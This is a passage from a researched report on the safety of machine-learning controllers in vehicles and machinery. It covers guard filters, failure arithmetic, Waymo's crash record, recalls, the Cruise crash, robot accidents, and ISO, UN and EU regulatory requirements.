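The cart slows down smoothly and never comes closer than 1 metre, whatever the AI asks for. Engineers can prove this from the formula without knowing how the AI reached its decisions. The proof assumes that the cart can change speed almost at once, that the person stands still and that the measured distance is correct. A heavier machine or a moving person requires a more complicated formula with a larger margin.

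Hitachi simulated an automated vehicle working among people and other machines, and found that the filter cut excessive stops by 89% compared with a conventional emergency stop. In the simulation, then, the filter helped keep the machine running, but this does not establish how often it would let a dangerous command through. A simulation also contains only the hazards that its makers thought of, and the filter cannot check commands against a constraint that the engineers left out.

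Some newer designs also make the guard more complex. Hitachi has worked with another German institute, Fraunhofer IESE, on technology that switches between safety functions while a machine operates, and tested it on a self-driving vehicle. Switching may let the machine work more efficiently when there is less danger, but engineers then have to show that the system always selects the right function, including during the switch.

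### When the guard fails together with the controller

A guard can greatly reduce accidents, as long as it does not fail at the same time as the thing it guards. If a learned controller makes a dangerous error once a year, and its guard independently fails once in 1,000 demands, there will be an accident about once in 1,000 years. Testing can support both figures, since 3,000 demands without a failure are enough for the guard.

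Suppose that 1% of the controller's errors come from something that also disables the protection, such as dust on a sensor they share. Those errors alone cause 0.01 accidents a year. The other 99% add 0.00099, for a total of 0.01099, or one accident in about 91 years. The table shows the results for different shares, and for protection that is ten times better.

| Share of errors that also blind the protection | Protection fails once in 1,000 demands | Protection fails once in 10,000 demands |
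|---|---|---|
| None | One accident in 1,000 years | One in 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | One in 500 years | One in 909 years |
| 1% | One in 91 years | One in 99 years |
| 10% | One in 10 years | One in 10 years |

Once the share reaches 1%, making the protection ten times more reliable gains only eight years, so the money would be better spent on giving the protection a different sensor.

It is difficult to show that only a small share of the controller's errors also blind the protection. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 errors, none of which blinded the protection, to support a share of 0.1%. They can provoke errors in a laboratory, but only from causes they know about. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in a popular form of backup, where separate teams write different programs for the same job. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical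 Software Reliability*, they argue that when the target is extremely strict, experiments cannot justify assuming that these programs fail independently.

Backing up one learned model with another is probably worse. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different companies. Vision models for trucks are a different technology, but they may well share training data and therefore gaps. A laser scanner that measures distance can detect that something is in the way without recognising it as a worker carrying plywood.

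If the guard is very simple, engineers can argue that it probably contains no faults at all, which is a better argument than claiming that it and the AI fail independently. Whether the guard contains a fault was settled when they wrote it, so this does not depend on which situation confuses the AI. If they are justified in being 99.9% sure that the guard is flawless, the chance that both programs fail is at most one-thousandth of the AI's error rate. Such confidence is plausible for a short program that compares a distance with a limit, but not for a neural network with millions of parameters. The guard's sensors and brakes can still fail, so they need a separate analysis.

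Commercial robots show how hard it is to keep protection separate from ordinary control. Computertrends' *Nvidia vyvíjí bezpečnostní systém pro provoz AI robotů* reports that the chip company Nvidia extended its Halos safety platform to robots in June 2026. The platform's computing module has a dedicated safety processor and can run both the robot's ordinary control and the system that supervises it. Agility Robotics uses the platform in Digit 5, a humanoid robot meant to work near people without barriers. Earlier Digit robots also relied on sensors placed around their work area, but Digit 5 carries its safety sensors with it.

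This makes the robot far easier to move between sites. It also puts the controller and the protection in the same body, where a hard knock, overheating or a power fault could affect both. Nvidia isolates the safety calculations from other processes and checks for damaged sensor data, which should catch some of these problems. A sensor fixed to the wall would avoid most of them.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

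The guard also needs a safe action to trigger. For a saw or a slow cart, that usually means cutting the power, but a robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) advises automation teams to define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses permission to continue. A reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards.

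In fast traffic there may be no simple safe state. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes four seconds and 55 metres to stop. A car following one second behind has a gap of 28 metres. If its driver takes a second and a half to react, it will travel 42 metres before braking and will hit the car in front. A guard that braked hard at every doubtful command would cause crashes of its own, much as Cruise's robotaxi did when it stopped in the middle of a junction.

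The car has to slow down gradually, find a gap and pull over. To do that, the backup must detect lanes and other vehicles and predict how they will move, which a short program that compares two numbers cannot do. These tasks are also much of what made the learned driver hard to assess.

The backup has an easier job in one respect, because it only has to drive for a minute or so. Suppose the main system hands over control once in 1,000 hours. To keep fatal crashes after handovers down to the human rate of one in 3.6 million hours, the backup can fail fatally in no more than one handover in 3,600. Supporting that figure would take about 10,800 successful handovers, which a developer could attempt on a test track. Testing the whole car would take 10.8 million hours on the road. But the calculation covers only the failures that the car notices. If the main system mistakes a lorry for open sky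 and the backup's sensors do not contradict it, there is no handover, so the proof of safety still depends on the learned driver.

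## What the record of driverless vehicles and autonomous machines shows

Alphabet's Waymo is the only American operator of driverless cars that publishes how far they travel, so most of what anyone knows about the safety of driving software trained on data comes from its record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that people driving as far in the same places would have had about 1,023 crashes that injured someone, including 58 that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had about 182 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer, and about 3 that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer.

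The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
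| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened at junctions. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes they still have, and in most of these the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an independent finding that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

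### How Waymo built the human comparison

Waymo's researchers started with police records of crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

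The last step raises the human rate by almost half. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The choice of area matters more for individual cities. Waymo's cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human benchmarks are 1.95 and 6.71. Waymo can therefore report a 71% reduction in Phoenix and a 90% reduction in San Francisco, even though its cars have a slightly higher injury crash rate in San Francisco.

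Waymo did this analysis itself, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and releases the mileage and crash identifiers so that others can repeat the calculation. The results have changed little as the mileage has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists reductions of 96% at junctions and 92% for pedestrians from a peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles. After nearly five times that distance, the figures are 96% and 93%.

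### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research body, made its own comparison using crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. For most of that time, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report a dent to the police. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, the researchers therefore judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of the remaining 736 met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

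Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, because there were only 64 crashes. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

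The two analyses agree much less about particular cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, while Waymo reports a larger reduction in injuries in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting by area may explain some of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, although the cars had driven relatively little there.

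Another dispute arises because robotaxis often travel without passengers, and a crash of an empty car can hurt only people outside it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all American operators, found nobody aboard in 52.1% of driverless crashes. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28.1% of crashes of driverless cars injured someone, against 65.6% of crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the injury share rose to 43.8%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

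Waymo replies that its airbag figures don't depend on whether anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%. A rough calculation supports this reply. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the proportion Jang found for occupied cars, there would be about 284 instead of 182, still 72% fewer than the human benchmark. Dropping the correction for unreported human crashes as well would leave a reduction of 59%. The size of Waymo's advantage is debatable, but these two objections together do not eliminate it.

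*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study which found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking therefore explains only a small part of the difference, although some critics say it is the main reason for Waymo's results because many people drive old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

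Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, says safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car. If a stationary robotaxi made one driver swerve into another, the collision would not count. Waymo excludes such crashes because police data on human drivers exclude them too, which makes the comparison fair but leaves some harm unmeasured.

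Driverless cars are often stationary in the crashes that count. In collisions between vehicles on crossing paths, Jang found the driverless car was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars.

Researchers also depend on the companies' descriptions of what happened. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts and compared the results with data on where the vehicles touched. The contact data showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 that way. Jang attributes the difference to how operators word their accounts.

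### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fatal crash rate for American drivers has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The estimate is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways.

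Waymo's record includes at least one death. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper's report on Waymo's crash figures, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the death counts in any comparison that ignores fault. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, they would have an 11% to 20% chance of at most one fatal crash over this distance.

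Waymo would need to drive about 2.2 billion miles, eight times its present total, to show by road testing alone that its cars have half as many fatal crashes as human drivers. It added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would need almost ten more years, and it would change the software many times in that period. It could show an advantage sooner if its cars are in fact safer than that.

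The sharp fall in serious injuries is encouraging, because many of the same crashes could have killed someone. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Humans had caused or failed to avoid these crashes, so the simulations provide little evidence about deadly mistakes that only a machine would make.

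### One flaw in every car

Three recalls show how vehicles in a fleet can share a dangerous flaw even when the fleet's average safety record is good. In the United States, a vehicle recall can be a software update that doesn't require a visit to a workshop.

The earliest concerned school buses. Waymo's cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drive on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was that the software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses, and this feature had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then began to classify a waiting Waymo as an obstruction to the bus, so the car moved off.

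All 3,067 cars in the recall had the defect. Waymo linked 12 police citations to it, but there were no collisions. The new release introduced the defect, so the safe miles driven by older versions could not have revealed it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down before driving in, and the flood carried it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). A simple rule against entering suspected deep water might have prevented the accident. Better cameras alone would not have, because the car had already detected the hazard.

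NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. Waymo restricted driving the same day in places and weather where fast roads might flood, narrowing the cars' operational design domain while it worked on a permanent fix.

The third recall shows that an initial fix may not cover the whole problem. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. A passenger in one car told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

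Waymo said the vehicles behaved this way because they failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). All of them received new software between 16 and 29 June.

Because the cars share software, one correction can reach thousands of them in two weeks, faster than thousands of human drivers could be retrained. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much harm the flaw does first. The flaws in these cases appear to have done little harm, so the injury rate was almost useless as a warning. Waymo's 82% figure excludes the freeway errors because it covers only surface streets.

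### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, which Cruise's outside lawyers hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. In June 2022, a Cruise car had caused a crash by stopping when it should have kept moving, but this time the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a safe fallback only if the software has correctly identified what just happened, and here the fallback depended on the same system that had failed to do so.

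The next day, Cruise staff met officials and tried to show them the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise explained the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other things.

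California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

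The permit system worked in that California could take the cars off the road quickly. But the state didn't act until three weeks after the crash, partly because it depended on the company to explain what its car had done.

### Driver assistance

Crashes involving driver-assistance systems should be analyzed separately, because a human is supposed to supervise the machine. A bad safety record may reflect poor software, poor human supervision, or both. IIHS warns that the monotony of monitoring these systems wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust them too much.

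The National Transportation Safety Board investigated a Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. It concluded that Tesla's Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards a concrete barrier, and that the driver, Walter Huang, did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. His family sued, alleging that the design was defective. Tesla settled in April 2024, so no jury ruled on that allegation.

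In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and awarded about $243 million against the company. The driver had Autopilot on but was pressing the accelerator and reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and said it would appeal.

NHTSA has looked for patterns across many crashes. In April 2024 it closed a long investigation of Autopilot after identifying 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2024 it began investigating Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation does not establish that the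 system was defective.

In March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui, China. By Xiaomi's account, the car was steering itself at 116 kilometres per hour towards roadworks that had closed the lane. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier at about 97 kilometres per hour, no more than four seconds after the warning.

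A relative said the doors would not open after the crash, but Xiaomi said at the time that it could not confirm this. Even if Xiaomi's timeline is right, it raises doubts about the design, because a system that hands control back seconds before an impact relies on the driver to respond with very little time.

### Haul trucks, ports and farms

Mines have run driverless haul trucks for well over a decade, but no regulator appears to publish an accident rate per operating hour for them, or for autonomous port vehicles or tractors. Investigations of individual accidents help explain how these machines fail, but not how often.

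One such report comes from the mines regulator in Western Australia. In August 2014, an autonomous haul truck turned across the path of a water cart with a driver in it. The truck detected the cart and braked, but too late to avoid a collision. The regulator partly blamed how the mine managed changes to the roads in the truck's control system. The truck followed its assigned route, but the cart's driver did not know the route. This cause would not appear in a count of the vision software's mistakes.

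Even if a mine published its operating hours, a year in which fifty trucks each ran 6,000 hours without injuring anyone would rule out only rates above about one injury per 100,000 hours.

Mines also keep most people out of the areas where driverless trucks work. If such a record showed fewer injuries, that would be a real benefit of automation, but it would not show that the trucks were good at avoiding people. A mining record would be a poor guide to the safety of a driverless tractor, because a farm has fewer barriers and the tractor may meet a child or a walker whom nobody expected.

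### Factory robots

Factory robots have a longer record, and most of it predates learned components. Larry Layne, who compiled the 41 American deaths that Schneier and Ottenheimer cite, found that 83% involved stationary robots. In many cases, a robot struck the victim during maintenance, which requires people to go inside the barriers that normally protect them.

In June 2016, Regina Elsea, aged 20, entered a robot's enclosure at the Ajin car-parts plant in Alabama to deal with a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. Federal safety inspectors found that the company had not made sure workers cut the power before going in, and in 2020 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over her death. Cutting the power would have prevented the death without any improvement in the robot's intelligence.

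In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing centre in South Korea killed a man who was checking its sensor by seizing him and pressing him against a conveyor belt. Police initially suspected that it had mistaken him for a box of peppers. If so, the recognition error contributed directly to his death, and better software could reduce such errors.

The 41 deaths average fewer than two a year, but the count does not include how many hours people spent within reach of the robots. Without those hours, the count cannot be used to judge whether a humanoid robot working without barriers is safer or more dangerous than a fixed arm behind a fence.

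### Other makers, new places and rare disasters

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but without their mileage it could not calculate how often either crashed. Driverless crashes are also hard to identify, because companies fill in the federal crash form differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, whereas Cruise listed a remote operator. A researcher who searched only for "None" in the 2021–2024 data would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company.

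The record also covers only the places where the cars drove. Waymo says its cities get no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts saying that its cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Its 271 million miles are strong evidence about injuries on mapped streets in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but much weaker evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis or about freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a comparison.

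David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Larger fleets will produce better estimates of common injuries, but a single flaw in them can affect more cars.

The record so far is too short to rule out a large accident of that kind. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. If a faulty update made hundreds of cars crash on the same day once every ten years on average, there would still be about a 55% chance of going six years without such a day.

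## What the rules for vehicles, machinery and nuclear plants require

No one can test-drive a fleet of vehicles far enough before sale to rule out rare disasters. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what other evidence to accept, who must supply it, and whether it is required before the machine is used or only after something has gone wrong. The rules for cars, industrial machinery and reactors differ on all three points, and none sets a failure rate specifically for components built with machine learning.

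### Four standards for cars

Much of the technical detail is in standards, which companies follow voluntarily or because a regulator accepts them as evidence. Four of them matter most for driving software.

| Standard | Danger it addresses | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronics or software that malfunction | Grade each malfunction and apply stricter methods to the worst |
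| ISO 21448 | A design that works as intended but is inadequate for the road | Find dangerous situations and reduce the risk they pose |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors that come from AI | Set safety requirements for the model and its data, and argue that it meets them |
| UL 4600 | Gaps in the overall argument for a driverless product | Write a safety case and have independent assessors check it |

ISO 26262 has its own version of the safety integrity levels, running from A to D. Developers score each malfunction for how badly it could hurt someone (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where that could happen (up to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A.

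A steering fault that could pull a car into oncoming traffic on the roads where it spends most of its time scores 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If at least 90% of drivers could correct the steering in time, the fault scores 2 for controllability, which gives level C. With nobody at the wheel, the controllability score rises to 3 and the fault becomes level D. The same software therefore has to meet a stricter standard in a car without a driver, because no person can catch its mistakes.

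At level D, random hardware faults should cause the safety function to fail less than about once in 100 million hours. The standard sets no equivalent figure for software. It requires developers to use more rigorous design and testing methods, but does not specify how often the resulting program will fail.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as a vision model failing to recognise a worker carrying plywood. ISO 26262 does not really cover these cases. Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. They deal with the known dangers by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain, then search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have chosen and justified. The standard would also cover Waymo's cars entering freeway construction zones in 2026.

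ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. UL 4600 covers the whole product, including maintenance and the people who supervise it remotely, but sets no pass mark for driving skill. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that a developer must address or justify not addressing, and it requires measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

These standards set strict requirements for method, but they let the developer decide much of what counts as acceptable risk. Unless a law or a regulator sets the limit, the objection that Khlaaf and Myers West made to AI companies' safety frameworks could also apply to these standards.

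### Approval before sale

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also prove that their simulators are credible, fit the vehicles with data recorders and keep reporting on performance after sale.

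Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as built around a safety case, with no single performance measure that every car must meet. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests.

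The human benchmark is open to interpretation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes a version in which the benchmark was a "competent and careful" driver, but careful drivers differ from one country to the next. Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the idea. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that they might compare the car with a model of a reference driver or define how a careful driver behaves. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule in quite different ways, and approval authorities will have to judge whether both are good enough.

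The forum adopted two versions because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States, can write into their own law. The United Nations (2026) sent members formal notice of Regulation 185 only on 30 July, and the treaty gives them six months to object, so UN News can't be right that it will take effect in about a month. After the six months, the regulation will bind only the countries that have not objected or opted out.

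Some of those countries already want changes. On 1 October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group asked for a clarification of what happens when someone switches the system off. Their proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow certain systems to begin handing over control only after determining that the person is available to drive. The fatal Xiaomi crash in Anhui, where the driver took over seconds before impact, shows why the handover matters. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warns against treating the rules as "definitive validation of this technology".

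The European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, in place since 2022, give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable level of risk, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. The example rate is nearly three times as strict as Shladover's estimate for American drivers. A fleet would need to log 30 million hours without a death to support that rate through driving alone. This would take a thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years, so a manufacturer seeking approval has to rely on simulation, track tests and argument for most of its case.

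Vehicle software can change after approval, so a separate UN regulation requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approval, and to return to the authority if it does. This helps only if the manufacturer realises that the update matters. Waymo's engineers, for example, presumably thought the release that led to the school bus recall was an improvement.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise requires authorisation before a car may drive itself. A company must take legal responsibility for how the car drives, and a service with no driver on board needs a licensed operator. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously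 injured. This is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's incomplete reports after the October 2023 crash.

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet mandatory federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but no federal standard tests whether software can drive. A company can sell a driverless car that meets the equipment standards without showing NHTSA a safety case. If the car lacks required equipment such as a brake pedal, the company needs an exemption, which traditionally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

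NHTSA acts mainly after a problem appears. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order a recall. States decide who may operate on their roads, and California used that power to suspend Cruise. But a state with lighter rules can admit the same cars with much less evidence of safety.

Federal policy has moved slowly towards safety cases, without making them compulsory. NHTSA sought public comment on the UN draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and on 31 July it also invited comments on new guidance for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance's possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and driving through work zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. Guidance would not bind companies, so the United States is likely to depend on recalls for at least another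 year.

Recalls have worked fairly well for Waymo because its flaws were found before they did much harm. If one update caused hundreds of crashes at once, a recall would come too late, whereas an approval authority could at least have asked beforehand how the company tests its updates.

### Machinery that learns

On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace an older directive as the European Union's main law on industrial machines. It covers robots, presses, forklifts and many other machines, but not cars, farm tractors, aircraft or most household appliances. A driverless tractor and a driverless forklift can therefore come under different laws even if they use the same software to detect people.

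Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, except those on a two-part list. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess six categories in the stricter part, whatever standards the manufacturer has followed. Two of the six are safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the assessors examine only the learned safety system.

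Hand-fed circular saws and chainsaws are in the other part of the list, so their makers can avoid outside assessment by fully applying official standards. One legal ground for putting a category in the stricter part is uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. After a century of accidents, engineers know how saws hurt people, but they have much less experience with neural networks that decide when to stop a machine. The severity of accidents is evidently not why learned safety systems are in the stricter part, since a saw can cut off a hand in an instant.

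The law's criteria for deciding what belongs on the list resemble Shladover and Cummings's argument. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, must consider how severe and how reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how long they are exposed and whether they could avoid it.

The regulation also sets requirements for how control systems behave:

- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
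- The machine must not alter its own settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while it is learning.
- If it has self-evolving behaviour, it must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
- A self-evolving system must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to supply it to authorities for a year.

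No learned component could satisfy the first requirement literally. Another clause softens it by requiring manufacturers to come as close as they can when the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet. The text specifies no failure rate, so the assessor has to decide whether a manufacturer has come close enough.

The rules are more lenient about planned changes than a statistician would be. A modification counts as "substantial", and so can trigger a new assessment, only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its model every month may therefore be able to rely on the original assessment, as long as it analysed the hazards of retraining at the start. That analysis will probably be hard to do well because, as Tan points out, test results apply only to the version that engineers tested.

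### What counts as "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define the term, and Intertek (2025) sets out the two possible readings. The narrow reading covers only machines that keep learning after they are sold. The broad reading also covers models whose parameters changed during training and then stayed fixed. Most deployed models are fixed, so the broad reading would bring in far more products. Intertek sells certification, so it would gain business from the broad reading.

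There are arguments for both readings. The regulation repeatedly mentions a "learning phase" and hazards from the machine's "intended evolution", which fits a system that changes in use. But a fixed model's behaviour also comes from training, so the uncertainty that justifies outside assessment is nearly as great.

The dispute may not matter yet for some products. Logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people are on the same list as the saws. Their makers can skip outside assessment only if official standards cover every relevant requirement. Draft minutes from the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially for AI. Officials were reviewing around 670 standards and expected to add restrictions where the standards fell short. Under either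 interpretation, a manufacturer of a person detector that uses machine learning will probably need an outside assessor in January 2027. According to the minutes, the official guide to the regulation, which has a working group on AI, will be non-binding.

The regulation also encourages manufacturers to keep AI out of the safety function. If a learned controller moves a robot arm and a conventional guard stops the arm when someone comes near, the learned part does not ensure safety in the legal sense, so it does not put the machine on the stricter list. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends this arrangement, with speed limits, force limits and protective stops that the AI cannot override. But the law also gives manufacturers a reason to describe a learned component as only controlling the machine, so an assessor would need to check whether the guard provides all the protection.

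### The Digital Omnibus

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs, enabling human oversight and testing accuracy. These duties would originally have applied directly to AI safety components in machinery. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, and commentators have since contradicted one another on how the amendment affects machinery.

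The Mondaq commentary gives August 2027 as the date for the duties and treats the Omnibus as a proposal. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, lists machinery among the products that must comply with the AI Act by August 2028. In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the Omnibus has removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable duties.

The legal text supports the ETUC on this point. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only the rule that classifies it as high-risk and a few other provisions apply, and these do not include the duties on training data, logging and oversight.

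The Omnibus then requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. FEDIL therefore gives the right date but names the wrong law, and the Mondaq commentary is out of date.

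Cars, tractors, trains and aircraft were in Section B from the beginning. As a result, the AI Act will apply more directly to software that screens job applicants than to software that drives a car. Europe does not necessarily require less proof of safety for cars, because most of its rules for machines are outside AI legislation.

### The dispute over machinery

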